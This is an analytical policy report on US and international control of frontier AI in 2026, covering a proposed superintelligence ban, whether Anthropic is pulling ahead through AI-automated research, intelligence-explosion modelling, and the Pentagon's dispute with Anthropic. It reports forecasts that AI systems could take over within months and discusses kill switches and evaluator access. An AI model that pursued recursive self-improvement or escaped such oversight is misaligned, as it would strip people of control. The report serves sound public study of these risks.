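Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill in the US Congress on 23 September 2026. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence and immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years.

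The senator's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, adds a "corporate death penalty" and compares the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The Act would also make it American policy to seek international agreements and use export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Without such agreements, it would restrain American developers and leave foreign ones free to catch up.

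The pause, which supporters call temporary, has no fixed end. Its length would depend more on politics than on any finding about safety. Congress could prolong it by refusing to fund the department's staff, and a president who disliked it could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving weak rules.

The bill counts a system as superintelligent if it outperforms people in most domains or tasks, or if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Both criteria are hard to apply. A model might beat most people on examinations and still fail at a normal job, as the leading models did when Epoch AI tried them on its own staff's work. No developer can safely test whether a system could overthrow humanity. The earlier summary was stricter in one respect, because it also covered systems that only matched human performance across a broad range of tasks.

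A separate rule on "precursor" traits may matter more. *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critique in the libertarian magazine Reason, explains that the bill lists six characteristics that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them, including inside a company. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and another concerns hacking. The sponsors said in their press release that today's models can do both, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that the leading developers already have. Its criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

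The ban on possession could apply well beyond frontier developers. Someone who knowingly kept a copy of GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that broke into Firefox in Epoch AI's tests, might be committing a crime.

Supporters of a ban could answer that the rule has to cover these traits, because a law that applied only to finished superintelligence would take effect too late, and a developer that automates its research is the most likely to become the single winner. That is a good reason to regulate the traits, but the law would still need to define them clearly. Even a numerical limit would be hard to enforce. If the law banned AI that doubled the speed of progress, for example, METR's uncertain estimate for Anthropic would be exactly at the limit.

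Scher's treaty avoids most of this uncertainty by limiting compute, which inspectors can measure before a run begins, but it also bans many harmless models. The Act's precursor rule targets dangerous abilities, which developers often discover only after training. A narrower law could combine the two by using compute to decide which models the government tests and the test results to decide which it prohibits.

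Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks it could attract Republican votes. According to Reason, the current bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and never defines it. The current bill will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it.

### Countries without a frontier developer

Most governments could not ban frontier AI or take it over, because nobody builds it on their territory. But some control things that the leading developers need. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands makes the machines that print them. Japan and South Korea supply other essential parts. Canada, France and the Scandinavian countries have cheap industrial electricity, while Britain and Canada have many skilled researchers.

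Belfield argues that these countries could use their position to demand a real part in an American project. If Washington refused, they could withhold their resources and build their own. He concedes that this threat is only partly credible, since the East Asian countries rely on the United States for their defence. Money is another obstacle. In 2024 the European Commission was reportedly considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years, which is of the same order as what Anthropic raised in its November offering alone.

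The leverage from a chip embargo shrinks as a developer nears a decisive lead, because the chips it already owns keep working. If the leader has no other source of chips and its compute would otherwise grow 2.7-fold a year, Epoch AI's rate for private clusters, an embargo would have the following effect by the time the lead becomes decisive.

| Start of the embargo | Loss of compute compared with normal growth |
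|---|---|
| Two years before | 86% |
| One year before | 63% |
| Six months before | 39% |
| Three months before | 22% |

The leader could also make up some of the loss with better algorithms. The countries imposing the embargo would lose their best customers, and perhaps their access to the leader's AI. In June 2026, an American order cut foreign users off from an Anthropic model, which showed their dependence on American AI.

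Poorer countries have less to withhold. Belfield suggests a comparison with the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that supply genetic resources receive a share of the benefits. Writing and images from people in poorer countries might likewise count as a contribution to AI training. These countries could also offer to prevent the misuse of AI on their territory, since such misuse would threaten rich countries too. He leaves open how much bargaining power this would give them. A poor country can also seek better terms from another supplier while several developers compete, but not if one of them wins.

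As the danger becomes more obvious, more governments may be willing to act together, but by then they will have less to bargain with. They would do better to obtain lasting rights early, such as the right to a copy of the jointly trained model. In Belfield's design, a partnership could either let members use its model over the internet or send the weights to licensed organisations in each country. A member with the weights and enough chips to run them could keep using the model even if Washington cut off access, although the copy would gradually fall behind newer models.

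Built-in controls on chips would preserve more leverage. They could work like Bostrom's remote switch, with the keys held by the countries that helped make the chips. An embargo could then affect the chips a developer already had, and the losses in the table would depend less on timing. Engineers would need years to make such controls secure, and Washington would probably resist them as firmly as it would Bostrom's switch.

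## Is one developer pulling ahead?

How long any government keeps its leverage depends on how close the leading developers are and whether the gap between them is growing. Most of the five positions also depend on this. Sacks's case for leaving the industry alone assumed several companies of similar strength, and Forethought's objection to merging them is much weaker if one is about to win anyway.

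A developer pulls ahead when its rivals need more and more time to match what it can do. Ranking first is not enough, because some developer always ranks first. Five measures are relevant to whether one is pulling ahead.

| Measure | What would count as pulling ahead | Newest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | The gap to the second-best developer grows with each release | Three points between first and third on Epoch AI's index in October, or one to two months |
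| Research speed | One developer accelerates and its rivals do not | Anthropic at about twice its old pace; 1.4 times when all developers are pooled |
| Compute | One developer can use far more chips than the next | Commitments of $895 billion at Anthropic and $750 billion at OpenAI |
| Revenue | One developer earns enough to outspend the others for years | Anthropic above $65 billion a year in August |
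| Secrecy | A developer's best unreleased model is far better than anything on sale | Counting unreleased models raises the estimate of Anthropic's pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times |

### The leading public models

No developer has a clear lead on public benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score, and in October Mantell and Stewart reported that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with 169 points, while Gemini 4 Argon had 166. According to *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*, Anthropic's models had been gaining 15.7 points a year before February 2026. At that rate, the three-point gap equals 2.3 months of progress, and at twice that rate, just over one month.

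Gaps this small are close to the limits of measurement. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives Astra 166 points, while the October newsletter gives it 169, a difference as large as the gap between first and third. The order also changes with the subject. On Lee's figures, OpenAI's Astra set a record in mathematics, but Anthropic's Fable 5.1 beat it in software engineering by 167 to 164. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and finance, but still found it bad at software engineering. Anthropic's small lead in software probably matters more to whether there will be a single winner than OpenAI's lead in mathematics, because writing software is a large part of AI research.

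Anthropic has come closest to pulling ahead so far. Its best score rose by about eight points between 5 February and 7 April, a gain that had previously taken about six months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that this was a single data point and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it. Anthropic's advantage was also smaller in cybersecurity, where Mythos had caused most alarm. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from the same month, scored 162.

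Two proofs released on the same day in November suggest that the two companies are close in research as well as in products. On the 23rd, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in the theory of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes both. The shared date is limited evidence because companies choose when to publish. OpenAI may have had its proof for weeks, or may have rushed to release it. But a company far behind could not have published a proof that day unless it had worked from its rival's.

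### Open-weight and Chinese models

The followers are about three months behind on general benchmarks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a public proprietary model had matched its score. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177. On the day their weights came out, Meta's Llama 3.1 had been 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64. The gap in calendar time has not grown since 2024, although at Anthropic's doubled pace 93 days now bring as much progress as about six months did before.

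The gap is also wider on harder or more dangerous work. In July, Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 model as comparable to the best American models (Council on Foreign Relations, *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*). When the American and British governments then tested it on cyberattacks, it scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Barry found a smaller gap for GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model on Epoch's cybersecurity index (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). When Epoch tried models on its own staff's work, the open-weight ones struggled even with well-defined tasks.

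China may fall further behind. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months and lists export controls and a crackdown on distillation among the causes. But *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three American champions against a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese developers. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its methods from all of them, and the failure of any one Chinese company changes little.

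### Research speed inside Anthropic

The best evidence for a coming gap is METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. They found that Anthropic's scores on its own version of the Epoch index grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

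Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a steady pace with one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included, so outsiders could easily have missed it.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. A spurt that came from buying extra chips, which Todd thought might explain Mythos, would end when the company could buy no more. METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

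It is much less clear whether Anthropic is leaving its rivals behind. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers. If the rivals improved at 1.4 times the old pace and Anthropic at 1.9, Anthropic would gain half a month of old-pace progress on them every month, or six months in a year. Yet OpenAI's best public model tied with Anthropic's in October. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its growth, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Anthropic may also have started from further back, or be keeping its advantage in-house. METR studied one company, so its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

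Sceptics can also point out that METR's figure covers well-specified tasks. In Epoch's trial, the models did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which is much of what an AI researcher does. METR also found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" in this area.

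### Forecasts for 2027

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, tracks a milestone it calls the Superhuman AI Researcher. This is roughly the point at which a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead 2026) reported that its authors' forecasts had hardly changed. In the group's next update, on 10 November, five days after METR published, all the authors expected the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

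Lifland and colleagues start from METR's doubling and its guess that AI causes about 80% of it. They conclude that AI alone multiplies the pace of progress by 1.7, which fits the arithmetic (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). They then extend the trend in several ways.

| Method | When it predicts a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, restricted to runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 (median) |
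| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up gained per point on the Epoch index | July or December 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

Most of these results use figures from the same company, so they support one another less than they seem to. The group's model had also just underestimated the speed-up. In August, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of one this large by November, and the forecasters could not firmly explain the error. Others had also expected too little. Mowshowitz recalls that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

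Paul Christiano argued in 2014 that new technologies usually spread before one group can dominate. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause. The interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many others remain sceptical. But even the shortest of these forecasts is about when AI research becomes automatic, and if three companies reached that point within weeks of one another, there might still be no single winner.

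### How months could become an overwhelming lead

The theory of a runaway lead depends on a feedback loop. Once AI systems do the research, more efficient software lets the same chips run more of them, and they improve the software further. But each improvement is usually harder to find than the last. Economists describe the balance between these two effects with *r*, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

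To double its efficiency again, a developer must multiply its total research by 2^(1/*r*), but it now has twice the AI workforce to do it. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 times as long as the one before. The doublings speed up if *r* is above 1 and slow down if it is below 1.

Suppose, for illustration, that the leader's first doubling of software efficiency after full automation takes a month, that it gets no new chips and that nothing leaks. The table shows how much more efficient its software would be by the time a rival automates its own research.

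| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Rival one month behind | Rival three months behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | 2 times | 5 times | 14 times |
| 1 | The same | 2 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 2 times | 68 times | No limit |

The last entry means only that the formula breaks down after 3.4 months, when some physical limit would have to stop the growth. The strength of the feedback hardly matters when rivals are one month apart, since the leader is twice as efficient in every case, but it matters a great deal when they are three months apart. An eightfold advantage is like owning eight times as many chips, which would take over two years to acquire at the rate private computing clusters have grown. The leading companies are now between one and three months apart on public benchmarks, so small errors in measuring that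 gap greatly change the advantage one should expect.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought modelled this feedback more fully in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They varied three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up from full automation, the returns to further research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They thought such an explosion was about 60% likely to compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% likely to compress more than ten years into the same period. If that progress were spread evenly over the year, a three-month lead would equal at least nine months of progress at the old pace in the first case and at least 30 months in the second.

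Economies of scale could add to the effect. A developer with a better model earns more revenue, which it can spend on chips to train a still better one. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) puts Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion in August, and Todd notes that the company had caught up with OpenAI. But Anthropic's compute commitments equal nearly 14 years of revenue at that rate. So far investors and suppliers are financing the chips, and they can finance a rival's too.

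### What holds a leader back

Chips are the firmest limit, because better software does not increase the number available for experiments. If experiments matter as much as labour, as Cotra assumes, doubling the AI workforce raises research output by only about 41%. *r* must then reach 2 to keep the doublings at an even pace, and the 68-fold lead in the table's bottom row would shrink to eightfold.

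No developer is close to a monopoly of compute. Anthropic's commitments exceed OpenAI's by 19%, or about two months of growth at the private clusters' rate, and both companies rent most of what they use. The companies that own the compute are spending on a similar scale. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports that for 2026 Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. This keeps small firms out of the frontier but supports several large ones. Google has the best chance of combining an advantage in compute with one in models, since it owns its data centres and trains a leading model. A cloud company that supplies several developers also has a commercial reason not to let one of them become its only customer.

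Ideas are harder to contain than chips because they leak through publications, departing staff, distillation and theft. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the training recipe for a Superhuman AI Researcher developed soon, and perhaps its weights. METR found that Anthropic's acceleration comes from software, not chips. The feedback could therefore be fast, but the resulting advances could leave the company on a drive or in a departing employee's memory.

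Competition from cheaper models also limits the financial advantage. Cloutier and colleagues judge that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. They report that Fireworks, a company that runs models for customers, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume OpenAI's developer service handled at the end of March. If customers can buy nearly the same work for much less, the leader will struggle to turn a lead of a few months into money for the next round of chips. A leader that automated its research could escape this pressure only if its investors were willing to wait.

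### What would reveal a single winner

The strongest public sign that one developer is pulling ahead would be a longer catch-up time among the top three companies. If OpenAI and Google both needed six months to match Anthropic's best model, and then longer to match the next one, a single winner would look much more likely. If Kimi stayed three months behind while progress at the frontier doubled in speed, a single winner would look less likely, because the followers would be speeding up too.

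Inside the companies, it is important to compare how much research has sped up. One company would pull ahead if its research sped up threefold while research at the other two sped up 1.4-fold. A threefold speed-up at all three would leave them level, though it would be alarming for other reasons. It would be a further warning if the faster company began to hold back its best models for longer.

Officials can already follow public benchmarks, count large data centres and, now that Anthropic is a listed company, read its accounts. But they would learn little about research speed from published documents, as the events of August show. In its public risk report that month, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company thought it plausible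 that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from one of the private report's main indicators that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It concluded that the public report understated what was happening, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

By early November the company was telling prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thinks the company had already met that threshold.

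METR's inspection shows that outsiders can measure research speed, but the fieldwork took eleven weeks. In the middle row of the table, where efficiency doubles every month, a developer would become nearly six times as efficient in that time. METR also depended on Anthropic's goodwill. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between capabilities and safety, and METR acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions. One member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, and received and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

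Congress could subpoena the unredacted evidence, as Mowshowitz urges, and would probably learn more from it than from another year of public benchmarks. But that evidence would only show the situation at one moment. Amodei and Altman have both said they support independent evaluators with employee-like access, and evaluators already in place could report a change within weeks. They would have to be at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at the same time and use the same measures, because an evaluator at one company can tell how fast it is progressing but not whether the others are keeping up.

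## Can a government exercise control lawfully and competently?

Evaluators inside AI companies depend on the companies' goodwill for access unless a government can compel it. American presidents already have powers they can use on AI developers, although Congress wrote most of them to deal with munitions, factories and foreign spies. Officials used several of these powers in 2026, and their conduct is the best evidence yet of how they might use stronger ones.

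### What a president can already order

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president demand information about an industry and require companies to accept defence orders and put them ahead of other business. President Biden used the Act in 2023 to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large computing clusters, as The Cairo Review notes, but President Trump revoked that order. Congress let the Act's power to requisition property lapse in 1953, so the Act no longer allows a takeover and can't support the seizure without payment that Ackerman proposes.

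It is less clear whether the Act could force a developer to supply a model on the government's terms. Commerce Department rules let a company refuse a priority order if the buyer won't meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company doesn't supply the item. A developer could argue that its ban on certain uses is a term of sale. The government could answer that this would let any supplier defeat the Act by writing conditions into its contracts. The government's case is weaker if it wants the company to retrain a model to do things it currently refuses, because the retrained model is arguably a new product. Wilful refusal to comply with an order carries a fine of at most $10,000 and up to a year in prison, though a court can also order a company to comply.

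Export controls are quicker to use. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before anyone sends sensitive technology abroad or shares it with a foreigner inside the United States. Officials can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Congress exempted such decisions from the law under which courts ordinarily review agencies, so a company challenging one has to show that Commerce violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded its powers. Developers could question whether a model's answer to a foreigner is an export, since the model weights stay on American servers. Commerce advised in 2009 that selling computing capacity over the internet was not an export. But a model's answers could contain controlled technical information, which would give the government a stronger argument.

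As a customer, the government can also choose its suppliers and insist on its own contract terms. Two statutes let the Pentagon exclude a supplier as a security risk.

Emergency powers are narrower than they sound. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. But it exempts "informational materials", and courts relied on that exemption in 2020 to stop restrictions on TikTok. The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the president take over a plant that refuses to fill a military order, if he pays the owner fairly. That power covers only orders for "articles or materials", and an AI model may be neither. The Communications Act lets him take control of facilities for wire communication in war or under threat of war, but nobody has tested whether those include AI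 data centres.

### What the steel seizure case forbids

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills just before a strike. He said a stoppage would endanger the troops, and he relied on his own constitutional powers instead of a statute. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. In 1947, Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes and had decided against it.

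Lawyers usually apply the test in Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action, uncertain when Congress is silent, and weakest when he acts against Congress's wishes. A president who seized an AI developer on his own authority would have a weak case. His lawyers could say that Congress has never considered and rejected such a seizure. They could also cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court treated related statutes and long acceptance by Congress as tacit approval of a presidential settlement with Iran. The company could reply that Congress deliberately let one seizure power lapse and kept only narrow ones, which suggests that it did not intend to give presidents a general power.

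Even with a statute, the government would have to pay, because the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation for private property, normally its market value. The clause also applies to temporary takeovers. After the army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the owner could claim for lost customers as well as for the use of the plant. A developer that spent two years under government control could make a similar but much larger claim.

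An order to hand over model weights is harder to classify, because the company would keep its own copy. Trade secrets count as property, and in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that the government can owe compensation for disclosing or using them after promising confidentiality. Running a government AI service on the weights would look much more like a taking than examining them for safety, which would resemble an ordinary inspection, for which the government rarely has to pay.

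The First Amendment's protection of speech may limit control over the models themselves. Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, argue that the Constitution generally protects what models produce, partly because users have a right to receive it. Salib (2024), in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, disagrees, arguing that a developer doesn't use its model to express any particular message. Blocking a model resembles stopping a publication, which courts very rarely allow, if the first view is right, but is closer to recalling a dangerous product if the second is. On either view, the Constitution protects what a company says about AI policy, so officials may not punish the company for its statements.

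### Seven steps in 2026

The Trump administration used only a few of these powers, and several of its main actions rested on persuasion.

| Date | Action | Authority | Who decided | Evidence shown | Company's recourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February–March | Exclusion of Anthropic | Procurement law, presidential directive | President and defence secretary | A four-page memo, written after the first orders | Reconsideration and lawsuits |
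| 2 June | Voluntary early access to models | President's control of federal agencies | President | General concern about cyberattacks | Decline to take part |
| 12 June | Two Anthropic models closed to foreigners | Export controls | Commerce Department | No detailed written evidence, according to Anthropic | Narrow grounds for a lawsuit |
| July | Approval of customer lists | None announced | White House, reportedly | None published | Unclear |
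| August | Framework for reviewing models | The June order | White House and agencies | None published | Decline to take part |
| September | Accord with the industry | Voluntary agreement | White House and companies | Not applicable | Decline to take part |
| October | 120-day task force | President's control of his officials | President | Not applicable | None needed yet |

### The Pentagon's ultimatum

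American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but that autumn the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". According to Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026), the Pentagon had just published a guide to acquiring rights in military AI systems, but the dispute showed that its strategy was conflicted.

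The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest official account of what followed. On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either exclude it as a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was thus threatening to treat the company either as a danger to national security or as essential.

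Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced on X that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on unrelated work.

The written justification came later, in a memo that Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research, dated 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He added that the company had wanted a role in approving operations, had become hostile in the press, and had questioned the use of Claude in one operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the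 January raid to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Some of this did not hold up under scrutiny. Anthropic offered evidence that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts or access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government did not rebut this. Government lawyers later backed away from the claim that the company had hidden access. The day after Hegseth signed the determination, Michael himself emailed Amodei to say that they were "very close" to an agreement.

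The Pentagon also had a better argument, which did not depend on a hidden switch. It has to replace its models as they age, and Anthropic decides how each new one will behave. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Michael also said Anthropic had proposed that officials phone it in real time to request an exception to one of its two bans. A commander could reasonably refuse to depend on such a call. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the pro-Trump think tank America First Policy Institute, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

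This is a good reason to buy from another company, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch. That reason does not justify barring a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the armed forces. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, points out that the Pentagon used a rarely invoked security law instead of ending the relationship through ordinary procurement channels.

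### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth relied on two statutes with different definitions of a supply-chain risk. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite results.

| | 2010 statute | 2018 statute |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | Any person |
| Disputed words | "Otherwise subvert" a system | "Otherwise manipulate" a system |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of appeals in Washington, D.C. |
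| Ruling on the designation | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by 2–1, 25 September |
| Did officials punish speech? | Yes | No |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a hearing beforehand and misapplied the 2010 statute. The statute requires the Pentagon to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and Lin found no sign in the record of which alternatives officials had considered. But she rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

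The Washington court read the 2018 statute much more broadly. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that "manipulate" does not require a bad motive. In his view the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought neighbouring words such as "sabotage" showed that Congress meant deliberate and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

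The two courts disagree about motive, though not necessarily about the statutes. The Washington judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. AEI's *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks* explains that to prove retaliation, a company has to show that its protected speech was a substantial or motivating reason for the penalty. Katsas found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and Hegseth had indeed told his department in January to put such a term in all its AI contracts. But Michael's own memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that speech played no causal part.

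Henderson's reading also seems safer for future suppliers. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. If that is enough to make a company a supply-chain risk, the Pentagon can threaten any developer with exclusion during a contract negotiation. CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar point in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Katsas answered the general worry by saying that elected officials and their appointees, not judges or companies, must balance the military risks.

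The Washington ruling keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's ruling blocks the wider government ban and the order to contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear its case, arguing that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the judges to agree to the rehearing, because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 20 November 2026).

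### A voluntary order and a compulsory one

On 2 June Trump signed an order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. Models had begun to find large numbers of unknown software flaws, and officials wanted time to protect government systems, banks and utilities before attackers could exploit the flaws. The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models qualified, using classified tests of their hacking ability. The developer could then release the model to "trusted partners" chosen together with officials before offering it more widely.

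The order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing or approval before release. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, reports that Trump had declined to sign a nearly identical text less than two weeks earlier because he feared it would stifle innovation. The main change was to cut the access period from 90 days to 30. The firm also wondered whether officials would use a voluntary review to extract concessions. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, note that the order has no penalties for staying out, though a company that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner.

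Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The directive covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone rather than try to separate users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

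Officials were worried that users could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's view. The Cairo Review reports that Amazon alerted officials to the weakness, and suggests that intelligence agencies were probably involved. The government had a good reason to keep the details from the public, since they might have helped attackers. But that does not explain why it could not give Anthropic a full account in confidence, when the Pentagon had earlier cleared the company for top-secret work.

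Forlini (2026) reports in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security, after which the models became available again. The episode ended without a court ruling or a public finding, so outsiders can't tell whether the original weakness justified the directive or whether the changes fixed it.

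The directive did not legally contradict the order of 2 June, because export controls are a separate power and the order's disclaimer covered only what the order itself might authorise. In practice, though, Anthropic needed official consent to sell two models it had already released. After that, other developers had good reason to treat official requests as more than advice.

### Customer lists and a secret framework

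OpenAI went through a review next, and officials worked closely with it before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. Later that month, CNBC reported that the White House was also deciding which organisations could use some restricted models. Anthropic had been choosing the members of Project Glasswing, through which it offered Mythos for cyber defence, and OpenAI had run a similar programme called Daybreak. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the government now had to approve both membership lists (Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*). The White House said participation was voluntary.

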